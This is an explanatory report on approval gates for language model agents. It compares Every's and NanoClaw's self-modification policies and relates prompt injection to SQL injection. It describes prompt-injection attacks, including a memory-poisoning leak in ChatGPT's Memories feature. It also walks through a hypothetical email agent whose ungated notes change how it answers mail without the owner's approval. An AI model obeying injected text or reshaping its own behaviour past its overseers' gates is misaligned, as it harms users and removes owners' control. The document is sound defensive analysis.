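# Whether approval gates can separate instructions from data in language model agents

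## Instructions, data and approval gates in language model agents

A language model agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop, so that it can read and write files and operate other software. People use agents to write code, answer email and do research on the web. Since an agent acts on real systems, most products put an approval gate in front of some of its actions. The gate holds a proposed edit or command until a person or another program allows it.

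Approving every action is tiresome, so some oversight policies require approval only for an agent's edits to "logic", roughly the code and settings that determine what a system does. Edits to "data", roughly the material the system works on, need no approval. This division is sensible in conventional software, where data such as an address list is not executed. A language model, however, can act on any text it reads, so a file of notes may steer it as effectively as a program would.

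### How an agent works

The program around the model is called the harness, though some developers call it the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* similarly describes the harness as the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The distinction matters for security because the harness is conventional code that does what its programmers wrote, whereas nobody can list in advance what text the model will produce.

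*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prepares the model's input. The harness first assembles a list: standing instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, user guidance gathered from several sources, a note of the current folder, and finally what the user typed. Each message in the list has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). OpenAI's server then turns the list into one prompt and converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that represent pieces of text.

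The model continues the sequence with tokens that form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to print the contents of a file. The model cannot print the file itself, so the harness does it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the model requests the file, and the harness adds the file's text to the same list as the user's request.

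*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines a model's context as the input token sequence for a single inference, which includes everything the model receives at that step, whatever its source. The harness always puts the system prompt, a fixed text describing the model's role and rules, at the front. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, and when the conversation exceeds a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list. In an early version, Bolin recounts, the model wrote a summary to replace the conversation, so a user's request and the contents of a file could end up in the same paragraph.

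Each session starts with a new context, so an agent must write down anything it is to carry over. The note has an effect only when its text enters the context of a later session.

### Instruction and data

An interpreter, in the broad sense, is anything that reads text and acts on it, such as a processor, a database engine, or a language model with a harness that carries out its requests. An instruction is text that an interpreter acts on as a command, while data is text that it uses as material for a task without taking commands from it. These definitions classify text by how an interpreter uses it, not by its wording.

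The same text can be an instruction or data, depending on what reads it and for what task. A spell checker would find no mistakes in the sentence "always run the tests before replying", and a scan for executable code would find nothing, since Python would reject the sentence as a syntax error. Suppose a team puts it in an instruction file, a plain-text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads to guide the agent. A coding agent that reads it there will probably run the tests, so the sentence is an instruction. If someone asks the same agent to translate the file into French, the agent should translate the sentence without running the tests, so the sentence is data. If someone then asks the agent to set up the project as the file describes, the sentence is an instruction again, although the file hasn't changed.

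Kariyappa and Suh (2026) formalise the point in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. They treat a context $C$ as a time-ordered list of messages, each with a privilege level. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool output. Every message $m$ has an instruction component $\psi_I(m, C)$, the behaviour it calls for, and a data component $\psi_D(m, C)$, the content that the model processes without acting on it. Both components depend on the whole context as well as the message. In their example, someone outside a company emails to ask when its next model will come out, and the system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. If the user asks the agent to summarise new mail, the email's instruction component is empty. If the user asks it to respond to new mail, the same email contains an instruction to disclose the date, which conflicts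 with the system prompt. They conclude, "A message is not inherently an instruction or data."

Engineers who have to provide guarantees need a stricter distinction between instructions and data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets three conditions for "command–data separation". First, the class of an input must come from an authenticated channel or a fixed property of its representation, never from a guess about its content. Second, the system must be able to check the class before anything executes, and an attacker must be unable to alter it. Third, no input classed as data may trigger operations reserved for commands. Under these conditions an input's class stays fixed regardless of the task, whereas Kariyappa and Suh describe a text's role as changing with the task. A language model alone cannot provide this fixed separation, because it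 processes all tokens alike.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if its user or developer had written it. The name dates from September 2022, after the programmer Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would instead obey a contrary request inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem and traced it to developers joining their own wording and untrusted text into a single string. Willison hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but wrote in an April 2023 update that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. Four days after the original post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that older kinds of injection attack had known fixes and this one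 had none.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model does not handle instructions and data separately and only predicts the next token from the text so far. In the article's example, a candidate hides a request for an interview in a CV, and the recruiter's CV-scoring system may grant it.

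Developers have tried to train models to distinguish instructions from data. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the spec's rule that, by default, models must treat instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a ranking in which each instruction has an authority level. But the model has to apply the ranking itself, and other features of the text can outweigh it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports a test on gpt-oss and Qwen models, with competing instructions embedded in an operator's prompt, a user's request, a repository file and a page of saved notes. The later line won more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode,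 even though a line's position doesn't show who wrote it.

In 2022 the usual damage was an embarrassing reply, as when a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot posted nonsense at the request of strangers. David C says the worst case for an agent with tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, analyses eleven published attacks. In one, an untrusted document or website could add text to the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which stores what the app has learned about a user. That text then made the app leak the user's later conversations to an outsider, even in sessions that never opened the document or website.

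Many tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds in files or on web pages, so a simple ban on doing so would not work for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that users give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to find the rest. For example, an agent that learns to use a service from its documentation is following new instructions from data, as the user wanted. The rule therefore has to separate the instructions an agent should follow from those it should not, and according to the paper, no established policy for agents does this.

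### What an approval gate receives

An approval gate does not depend on the model's judgment, because the harness operates the gate. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the harness enforces permission rules, while text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes only what the model attempts. A model deceived by an injected request still cannot run a command that the gate is holding. OpenAI makes a related distinction for Codex between a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when the agent must ask for approval.

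Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* sets out what reaches the person or program that decides. When the model requests a tool that no rule has already approved, the harness pauses, for as long as necessary, and passes on the name of the tool and its input:

| Proposed action | What the gate receives |
|---|---|
| Run a shell command | The command, a description of it, a time limit |
| Write a file | The path and the full content |
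| Edit a file | The path, the old text and the new text |

The reviewer may allow the action, allow it with changed input, or refuse it and give a reason, which the model then reads. The model writes the tool input, including the description of a command, so the description is the model's own account of what the command is for.

This describes the action well but reveals little about its consequences. Even for a command, the gate evaluates text. Anthropic warns that a rule on shell commands matches the command as the model wrote it and is not a security boundary around the program. Still, a command takes effect soon after approval, on a machine the reviewer could inspect, whereas an edit to a text file takes effect, if at all, when a later session reads the file. The effect then depends on the task and the rest of the context. In Kariyappa and Suh's notation, the gate has $m$ but needs $\psi_I(m,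 C)$ for a $C$ that does not exist yet. The file's path helps a little, since a careful reviewer will be wary of a file that the harness loads into every session. But an agent can open any file it has permission to read, and the diff does not show which sessions will read the edited file.

### The logic/data policy

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval at runtime in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026. They also write that one request to refactor a module can set off dozens of prompts, and that people who face that many stop reading them. A logic/data policy is meant to reserve the reviewer's attention for the edits that most need it. It classifies each edit as logic or data, typically by the file's path or type, then sends the logic edits to the gate and lets the data edits through.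 At least two published policies for agents take roughly this form.

Whether such a policy works depends on whether anyone can know the class of an edit when the agent makes it, and whether anything enforces that class when an interpreter later reads the text. Some conventional computing systems provide this kind of enforcement by refusing to execute anything in memory that a program can write to, whatever the programmer believed was stored there. Without such enforcement, labeling a file "data" is only a prediction about how future readers will treat it.

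An agent that answers email for a bicycle shop illustrates the difficulty. Its folder holds a script that sends replies, a settings file, and customer-notes.md, where the agent records what it learns about customers. The harness loads these notes at the start of each session. The owner classifies the script and the settings as logic and the notes as data.

On Monday a customer, Ms Hale, asks for her invoice as a PDF. The agent sends it and adds a line to the notes: "Ms Hale prefers invoices as PDF attachments." The harness checks the path, which is in the data class, and saves the edit without requiring approval. On Thursday Ms Hale orders a tyre in a new session. The agent's only record of Monday's conversation is the notes, and it attaches a PDF. The owner is pleased, since this is what the notes are for.

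Over the following week, two more customers ask for PDFs, and the agent adds another line: "Customers like to get a PDF invoice with every reply." This edit also goes through. In the next session, the agent attaches an invoice to every message it sends, including a reply to someone who only asked about opening hours. The only harm is that some customers are puzzled, but the shop now answers its mail differently, and the owner never approved the change. The gate would have held the same change if the agent had made it in the script that sends replies.

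No attacker took part. Both lines are phrased as observations, not commands, so a filter for imperatives would pass them, and a rule based on path cannot tell them apart. A careful reviewer might have flagged the words "every reply", but only as a guess, because the line is harmless if the owner only ever asks the agent to count how many customers want PDFs.

Nothing enforces the notes' class when a session reads them, either. The harness could introduce the file with a remark that it contains reference material and no instructions, but that remark would be more text in the same context, which the model might or might not follow. If the model followed it to the letter, Ms Hale would stop getting her PDFs. The owner could instead replace the free text with a form that has a fixed field for each customer's invoice format, and let the script read the field. This would work for invoice formats,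 but the agent could no longer record that a customer is deaf and would rather not get phone calls unless the form had a field for it.

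## Two published policies that treat code edits and text edits differently

Developers have published two sets of rules that sort an agent's edits much as in the imaginary bicycle shop. One comes from a design guide by Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes software. The other comes from NanoClaw, an assistant that people message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Both let an agent write most text files without approval. But Every's guide requires approval for changes to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, while NanoClaw lets an agent rewrite its own standing instructions at any time.

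### Every's gate for code files

The company Every maintains compound-engineering, a plugin for Claude Code and other coding agents. The plugin consists of skills, which are folders of written guidance, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Dan Shipper, Every's co-founder and chief executive, worked with Anthropic's model Claude to write a guide to building software around agents, and published it on Every's website and as a skill in the plugin. Every's *Compound Engineering*, a later README for the plugin, lists 29 skills and no longer includes the guide, but copies of the guide's reference pages are still online.

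One of these, *Self modification*, covers agents that can edit their own code and prompts. Every's sample of an approval gate for such an agent is a tool named `write_file`. The agent calls it with a path and the new content of the file, and the tool then works as follows:

1. It passes the path to a function called `isCodeFile`. The function never receives the content.
2. If the function returns true, the tool stores the new content in a list of pending changes and leaves the file on disk alone. It then produces a diff, which compares the old and new text, and returns the diff with a request to reply "yes".
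3. If the function returns false, the tool writes the file at once and reports that it has done so.

Every's policy leaves the body of `isCodeFile` for the developer to write. The obvious version would check the file's extension and require approval for TypeScript files but not Markdown files.

The check is part of the tool, in line with the advice in Every's *How to Build Agent-native* (2026) to put rules in tools rather than instructions.

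*Architecture patterns*, a companion page, has nearly the same sample but calls the function `requiresApproval`. It adds a tool that writes all the pending changes to disk together, so a single "yes" may cover several files. (Both samples are sketches, and neither includes the code that would confirm that the "yes" came from the user.) It also lists what belongs on each side of the gate:

| Needs approval | Needs no approval |
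|---|---|
| The agent's source code, `src/*.ts` | The agent's stored data, `data/` |
| The list of dependencies, `package.json` | Generated web content, `site/` |
| Changes to the system prompt | Documentation, `docs/` |

Unlike the other items in the left column, the system prompt is prose. In Every's example it is a Markdown file, `src/prompts/system.md`. A check for code extensions would let an edit to it through, so a developer has to name the file separately. Evidently, Every recognised that a text file can determine what an agent does.

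The example prompt is for a bot that collects feedback and rates its importance from 1 to 5. It includes the agent's note to itself that video walkthroughs should always get a 4 or 5, which it learned from feedback by someone called Dan. Under the list, the agent needs approval to add that note because it is in the system prompt. The agent could write the same sentence in a file under `data/` without approval, and the ratings could change just as much in any session where the agent read the file.

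Agents that follow Every's advice read such files. Shipper's *Agent-native Architectures* describes a file, `context.md`, that an agent reads at the start of each session and updates as things change. The sample file, for a reading assistant, records that the user prefers concise analysis and is reading *War and Peace*. Under the heading "My Guidelines", it also contains an instruction not to spoil books the user is reading. Every's list does not mention `context.md`. A gate based on file type would class the whole file as data, including the guidelines.

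### Every's rules for its own prose

The gate is also hard to reconcile with a principle from the same guide. Every's *ce-agent-native-architecture*, the main file of the skill, states: "To change behavior, edit prose, not code." Under this principle, a developer gives an agent simple tools, such as ones for reading and writing files, and describes the desired outcome in a prompt. Anyone who wants a different outcome rewrites the prompt.

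In an application built like this, the TypeScript files determine little of the agent's behaviour, so a gate on those files alone would miss most changes to it. Gating the system prompt as well would catch many of those changes. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its context file, its record of the user's preferences and any guidance it looks up during a task. Shipper counts "updating preferences" among the ways an agent can modify its own behaviour, alongside changing prompts and adjusting workflows.

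Every uses a different test for contributions to the plugin. *Agent Instructions*, the AGENTS.md file in the plugin's repository, requires a prefix on the description of each change, such as "feat" for a new feature or "docs" for documentation. Contributors must choose the prefix by what the change does, regardless of file extension. Files in the folders for skills and agents "are product code even though they are Markdown or JSON". "Docs" is only for files whose sole purpose is documentation.

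This rule governs labels in the project's history, not approval. The approval requirements are the same for prose and code, since every change to the main branch has to go through a pull request and pass automated tests.

Every also requires contributors to test a behavioural change to a skill differently from a change to a script. The ordinary test suite is enough for scripts and parsers. For skills, it directs contributors to a tool that starts a fresh agent with the edited text in its prompt, because an open Claude Code session keeps using the copy of the skill it loaded at the start. By contrast, the `write_file` sample shows the user only a diff, and it shows no diff for a notes file.

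The `docs/` folder can hold documentation in one project and guidance for the agent in another. Every's list for self-modifying agents lets edits to `docs/` through as documentation. But in a project that uses the compound-engineering plugin, one command writes lessons from finished work into `docs/solutions/`, and the brainstorming and planning commands read those lessons in later runs. Every calls this reuse "the whole point". Every isn't contradicting itself, because the list was meant for another kind of application, but a developer who copied it into a project with the plugin would leave edits to the agent's accumulated guidance ungated.

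### NanoClaw's table of surfaces

NanoClaw runs the agent for each chat group in a container, an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files and software that the host computer makes available to it. NanoClaw's *Agent self-modification* sorts what an agent might want to change about itself into four groups:

| What the agent wants to change | Approval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
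| Its `memory/` folder, its standing instructions (`instructions.prepend.md`) and its workspace files | None | The edit persists immediately, as a plain file on the host |
| System and JavaScript packages | An administrator | The host rebuilds the container's software and restarts it |
| MCP servers, which are programs that provide the agent with extra tools | An administrator | The host restarts the container |
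| Its own source code, the composed `CLAUDE.md` and the container's settings file | Not possible | The files are read-only |

The host enforces the read-only row without anyone having to judge an edit. It makes the agent's folder writable and then places read-only files on top of it, so any attempt by the agent to write to those files fails. Changes to source code go to a separate builder agent, and according to NanoClaw's *Self Customize* they stay small and reviewable.

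NanoClaw assembles the composed `CLAUDE.md`, an agent's instruction file, from scratch each time the agent starts, so the agent cannot alter it. Instead, the file's header directs the agent to `instructions.prepend.md` for changes to its standing instructions and to `memory/` for things to remember. NanoClaw also supplies its agents with a skill that explains this arrangement. *Self-Customization*, the copy of that skill on the Tessl registry, says the agent may edit its memory and standing instructions directly, without approval.

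A package request takes more steps. The agent submits a list of up to 20 package names and can add a reason. Software in the container checks the names against strict patterns, and the host checks them again, because the names will go into a shell command. NanoClaw then looks for an approver, first among the administrators of the agent's group, then among global administrators, then among owners. It sends the first one it can reach a direct message with a card showing the agent's name, the packages and the stated reason. If there is no eligible approver, the request fails immediately.

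The approver can accept, reject, or reject with a reason. If they choose the last option, NanoClaw asks for a one-line note and passes it on to the agent. If they don't write the note within about five minutes, NanoClaw treats the request as rejected without a reason. After an approval, the host carries out the whole change and asks the restarted agent to verify the packages and report back. Requests for tool servers follow the same procedure, and the card for these requests shows the command that would start the server.

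An agent can also install a JavaScript package in the workspace of a single session without approval. That installation does not carry over to other sessions, and NanoClaw recommends it for one-off tasks. NanoClaw therefore requires approval for package installations that persist, but not for edits to memory, which also persist.

The two kinds of change also leave different records. Packages and tool servers that an administrator has approved appear in the group's configuration, where one command lists them and another removes them. According to NanoClaw, memory and instruction edits have no approval trail. The memory and instructions are ordinary files in a folder without version history, so the owner has to read them to review edits, and has to change the text back or restore a backup to undo one.

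### Reasons to let text edits through

Much of the case for these policies is that approval requests would be a heavy burden on owners, since an agent may write to its notes several times in one conversation. Many owners would turn the notes off rather than approve each edit.

Often the user has already asked for the edit, too. In NanoClaw's example, a user tells the assistant to remember that they prefer short answers. Asking whether to save this would repeat a question the user has just answered. Shipper's guide treats any direct request as approval and considers gates only for actions an agent takes unasked. For those it proposes a scheme based on stakes and reversibility, in which an agent organises files without asking but needs explicit approval to send email. Code changes count as high-stakes but easy to reverse, so the agent suggests them and then applies them. (Claude contributed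 this scheme, and Shipper marks it as needing validation.) No customer or owner had asked for the shop's line about sending a PDF "with every reply", so its treatment under the scheme would depend on whether someone realised that a note could have high stakes.

Text files are also easy to inspect. Shipper recommends files over databases partly because users can open them, see what the agent wrote and correct it. The owner of the bicycle shop can read `customer-notes.md` and quickly delete a bad line without knowing how to program, whereas a bad change to a script would be harder for them to find. This advantage depends on somebody checking the file.

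To reverse an edit, the owner needs to know what the file contained before, and NanoClaw keeps no history of its memory folders. Every recommends the version-control system git as the basis for undoing an agent's changes, but the layout in *Architecture patterns* excludes `data/` from git, so a rollback there would restore the source code and leave the agent's data unchanged. Deleting the line also does not undo messages the agent has already sent. Shipper's standard for self-modification is that people can see what changed, understand the effects and roll the change back, whether through approvals or an audit log. Saving a dated copy of the notes after every edit would meet the first and third requirements without approval prompts, but the owner would still have to work out the effects.

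Code edits carry a risk that notes mostly lack. A faulty edit to an agent's source can stop the agent from starting, and then it cannot repair the mistake. In *Self modification*, Every therefore has the agent save its current state, build the new version, restart only if the build succeeds, and run a health check afterwards. A misleading note leaves the program running and would pass all these checks. So even someone who believes that notes steer an agent as strongly as code does has reason to put a gate on code edits.

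NanoClaw's main argument for requiring approval is that a request for more capability is "exactly what a prompt-injected agent would ask for". A package adds new software to the agent's computer, and a tool server may connect the agent to a system that it could not reach before. A sentence in a memory file can't install a program or open a new connection, so it can only influence how the agent uses the capabilities it already has.

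Even if an agent's own notes mislead it, the agent cannot read another group's files or copy raw API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to online services. NanoClaw gives each group's container access only to that group's files and keeps the keys outside the containers.

How much protection this offers depends on what the agent can already do. A container does not prevent a mail agent from sending mail, because sending mail is the agent's job. If the agent can read a customer's address and write to strangers, it can disclose the address without installing another package. The attack on ChatGPT's Memories feature also installed no software. The argument from capability works best for an agent with few powers and is weak for an assistant with access to someone's mailbox, calendar and files, which is the kind many people want.

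### Three sorting rules applied to the customer notes

Every's samples and NanoClaw's table sort changes by file type, by location or by the capability that the agent would gain. In the bicycle shop, the line "Customers like to get a PDF invoice with every reply" led the agent to attach invoices to all its mail. The agent could have produced the same result by editing the script that sends replies, or it might first have needed a package for creating PDFs. The rules treat these changes as follows:

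| Sorting rule | The line in `customer-notes.md` | The same change in the reply script | A package for creating PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type, as in `isCodeFile` | Goes through | Needs approval | Depends on how the developer writes the function |
| Location, as in Every's list | Goes through in `data/`, needs approval in the system prompt | Needs approval in `src/` | Needs approval |
| Capability gained, as in NanoClaw | Goes through | Goes through if the script is a workspace file | Needs approval |

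A rule based on file type is the easiest to program and the least informative. It treats the notes that the harness loads into every session the same as a saved letter that the agent may never open again, because both are Markdown files.

A rule based on location can reflect how the agent uses a file. The shop's owner could add `customer-notes.md` to the list of files that need approval, much as some coding agents protect the paths of their instruction files. The gate would then hold the line about every reply for approval, but it would also hold the line about Ms Hale's invoices and every other note the agent takes in a working day. The owner would again have to approve everything. Moving the notes to an unprotected folder would stop the interruptions but also remove the protection.

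Sorting edits by capability doesn't help with the notes, since the agent could already attach PDFs. It might not hold the change to the script for approval either. Every's list requires approval for changes to source code, but an agent in NanoClaw may freely edit any workspace file, including a script it has written for itself. NanoClaw's rules openly let an agent edit its standing instructions and don't depend on memory being inert, so in this respect they aren't really a logic/data policy. They limit what the agent can reach but give the owner little control over what it does within that limit. If the shop's agent had lacked a package for creating PDFs, an administrator would have received an approval card with the package's name and a reason such as "to send invoices", and would sensibly have approved it. No card would have appeared when the agent later began attaching an invoice to every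 reply.

The test in Every's contributor rules, which classifies a change by what it does, comes closest to catching the line, because the line changes the agent's behaviour. But the note that Ms Hale prefers PDFs also changes the agent's behaviour, which is why the agent wrote it down, and so does nearly every note worth keeping. Every's maintainers can apply their test because the plugin's skills are in their own folders, so they can check a change against a short list of paths. The shop's notes describe customers and guide the agent in the same sentences, so sorting the notes into folders can't separate the two.

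## SQL injection and parameterised queries

Websites had trouble keeping instructions and data apart long before language model agents existed. Many sites keep their records in a database and send it commands in SQL, a language for searching and changing tables. If a program builds a command by pasting in text that a visitor typed, the visitor may be able to change what the command does, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries dependably prevent this by making the database treat the visitor's text as data, whatever it contains.

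### How the flaw arises

The pseudonymous security researcher rain.forest.puppy (1998) gave the first public description of SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article for the hacker magazine *Phrack*. Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 database accepted several commands in one piece of text, so a visitor to a web page could add a command to the end of the page's own query. The visitor did not need the database's password because the page had already logged in. A colleague of the researcher reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

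The standard example is a page that looks up an account balance. A version of it appears in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit group that works on software security. Slightly adapted, the program inserts the visitor's text into a command like this:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '[visitor's text]'
```

The quotation marks mark where the name begins and ends. If the visitor types Hale, the database searches for Hale. If the visitor types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name, cannot parse the remaining letters and reports an error. The visitor has accidentally changed the structure of the command. An attacker can do this deliberately by typing an apostrophe followed by a condition that is always true, and the database will return every customer's balance.

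The database worked correctly in both cases. It received a single string and parsed it, working out its grammatical structure under the rules of SQL. It had no way to distinguish the programmer's characters from the visitor's, because the program discarded that information when it joined them. Willison traced prompt injection to the same habit of joining strings.

### How a parameterised query works

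In a parameterised query, the programmer writes a placeholder, often a question mark, where the visitor's text would have gone:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program sends the visitor's text separately. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, divides the work into three steps:

1. **Parse.** The database reads the text of the query and works out its structure and meaning. It keeps the result as a "prepared statement", which may not be ready to run because it lacks values.
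2. **Bind.** The database attaches the visitor's text to the placeholder as a value.
3. **Execute.** The database runs the completed statement.

When the query runs, the database compares the value with the names in the table. O'Brien now gets the right balance. If an attacker types the string that would have exposed every account, the database looks for a customer whose name is that entire string, and presumably finds none.

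Parameterised queries guarantee that a value cannot become a command, because the database finishes parsing the query before it uses the value. Nobody has to judge whether the text looks dangerous, so the protection covers attacks that no one has thought of yet. OWASP states that with this style of coding, the database "will always distinguish between code and data". Parameterised queries also meet the three conditions for command–data separation in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*: the channel through which text arrives determines whether it is treated as a command or as data, the visitor cannot change that classification, and a value cannot trigger a command.

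### Escaping and filtering

Programmers have also tried other remedies, such as escaping, and some still use them. Escaping changes the visitor's text before the program pastes it into the query, so that the database reads special characters as ordinary ones. In SQL this usually means doubling each apostrophe, which turns O'Brien into O''Brien. Escaping works only if the code that does it correctly predicts how the database will parse the result.

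The *Phrack* article had already described a failure of this kind. One type of page on Microsoft's web server doubled apostrophes automatically. But SQL does not need quotation marks around numbers, so a visitor could type a command after a phone number without using an apostrophe, and the escaping had no effect. rain.forest.puppy advised programmers to check that numeric fields contained only digits, but preferred keeping raw SQL out of web applications and passing the visitor's text as parameters to procedures stored in the database.

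Even the developers of a database can get escaping wrong. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes a flaw in four of the project's own escaping functions, which mishandled text with invalid character encoding. An attacker could exploit it where a program used the escaped text to build input for PostgreSQL's command-line tool. The project fixed it in five release series. Correct quoting does not help if the database runs code inside the quotation marks. An older paper, Astley and Rain Forest Puppy's *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, reported that the engine behind Microsoft Access would run Visual Basic code embedded in a string.

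Filtering rejects text that looks like an attack. SQL allows many ways of writing the same condition, so a filter that looks for known attacks will miss some, and one that rejects every apostrophe will also reject legitimate names such as O'Brien. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a joint alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, advised against relying on such methods. It called input sanitisation brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

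### Where the guarantee stops

A placeholder can stand only for a value. The database needs table names, column names and the keyword that sets the sort order when it parses the query, so a programmer cannot bind them afterwards. A page that lets visitors choose how to sort a list therefore has to build that part of the query another way. In February 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE recorded a critical flaw in the sorting clause of FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program.

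OWASP recommends that the program keep a list of permitted names and use the visitor's input only to choose among them, so that the visitor's text never enters the query. For the sort order, the program can convert the input to true or false and write the corresponding keyword itself.

A programmer can also undo the protection by pasting untrusted text into the query before the database parses it. TechTarget's *How to prevent SQL injection with prepared statements* gives an example of code that creates a prepared statement but builds its text from data an attacker controls.

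Parameterising a query also protects only that query. A parameterised query can safely store text that contains an attack. But if another part of the program later fetches that text and pastes it into a new query, the database will parse it as part of the command, and the attack will work. Security specialists call this second-order injection. A reviewer who looked only at the query that stored the text would have found nothing wrong, just as a reviewer of the bicycle shop's notes could not tell from an edit what a later session would do with it.

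Moving the shop's notes into a database would not help either. The agent could use a correctly parameterised query to store its line about sending a PDF "with every reply", and the database would not execute any of it. But the agent would still read the line in its next session and act on it, because the query makes the line data only for the database engine.

Binding a value also does not establish that the visitor is allowed to use it. A visitor who replaces their own account number with a neighbour's has still supplied a valid number. OWASP therefore advises developers to use parameterised queries and also restrict what each application's database account can read and change.

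### Why SQL injection persists

MySQL, another popular database, has had prepared statements since 2004, but many developers still build queries by joining strings. CISA and the FBI issued their alert in March 2024 after criminals used SQL injection against a file-transfer product made by Progress. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security company Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The agencies noted that others had considered such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

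SQL injection flaws are still common. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking by the US non-profit MITRE, puts SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, is first. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of SQL injection flaws in the data rose by almost 1,000, though the total number of reported vulnerabilities also grew and MITRE changed its counting method.

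David C, however, writes in the article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that SQL injection is now rare in websites. According to the article, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The two claims are compatible because MITRE counts reported flaws in all kinds of software, including packages that few people use, and does not measure how many working websites have one. SQL injection is also less prominent among flaws that criminals are known to use. MITRE links only four of the SQL injection flaws in its 2025 data to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection.

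New cases of SQL injection keep appearing. In August 2026, CISA added a flaw in Metabase, a data analysis tool, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the flaw let attackers without an account gain administrator access and steal data. That month, CISA also published a review of the vulnerabilities it had tracked over two years. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the catalogue's entries belong to types of weakness that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes the persistence of these old, well-understood flaws to organisational culture rather than technical difficulty.

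CISA and the FBI propose that companies stop leaving the choice to each developer. A company can give its programmers libraries that use parameterised queries by default, and check for these queries whenever someone submits a change. This check is a good approval gate because the source code shows whether a query has a placeholder or joins strings, regardless of what visitors type later. A program can do much of the checking. The bicycle shop's notes have no such feature to check for.

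### The NCSC's argument about prompt injection

David C noticed that many web security specialists saw prompt injection as a close relative of SQL injection, and thought the assumption dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix must exist. In both cases, a system acts on text that somebody supplied as data. But a database executes commands, whereas it stores values or uses them in queries, so engineers could build a mechanism that enforces the difference. A language model takes in tokens and predicts the next one, with no separate place for values, so a developer has nothing to bind a file to.

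Researchers are working on ways to detect injected text, to train models to put instructions ahead of data, and to highlight for a model which text is data. In David C's view, all of these lay the two concepts over a technology that does not distinguish between them. They may make attacks harder, but prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. (Some researchers go further and build models that mark data tokens internally, which is closer to having a placeholder.)

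The fact that a model only predicts the next token does not quite prove this, because a model could in principle learn never to continue a text as though a command in a file had come from the user. But it is hard to establish that a model has learned this for every file it might read. An engineer can establish that a database will never run a placeholder's contents as a command by examining how it parses queries. Developers can test a model on many files, but an attacker may find one that they didn't test. David C's hedged wording, "may never", seems about right.

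David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The web page in the *Phrack* article was a confused deputy because it used its own database login to run any command a visitor managed to add. Parameterised queries fixed that flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers should focus on reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. A language model may be unsuitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

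Most of the practical advice follows from this:

- Ordinary code, outside the model, should limit what the system can do.
- When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.
- Developers should log enough to notice an attack in progress, including failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts.
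- Developers should be wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request indefinitely, and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

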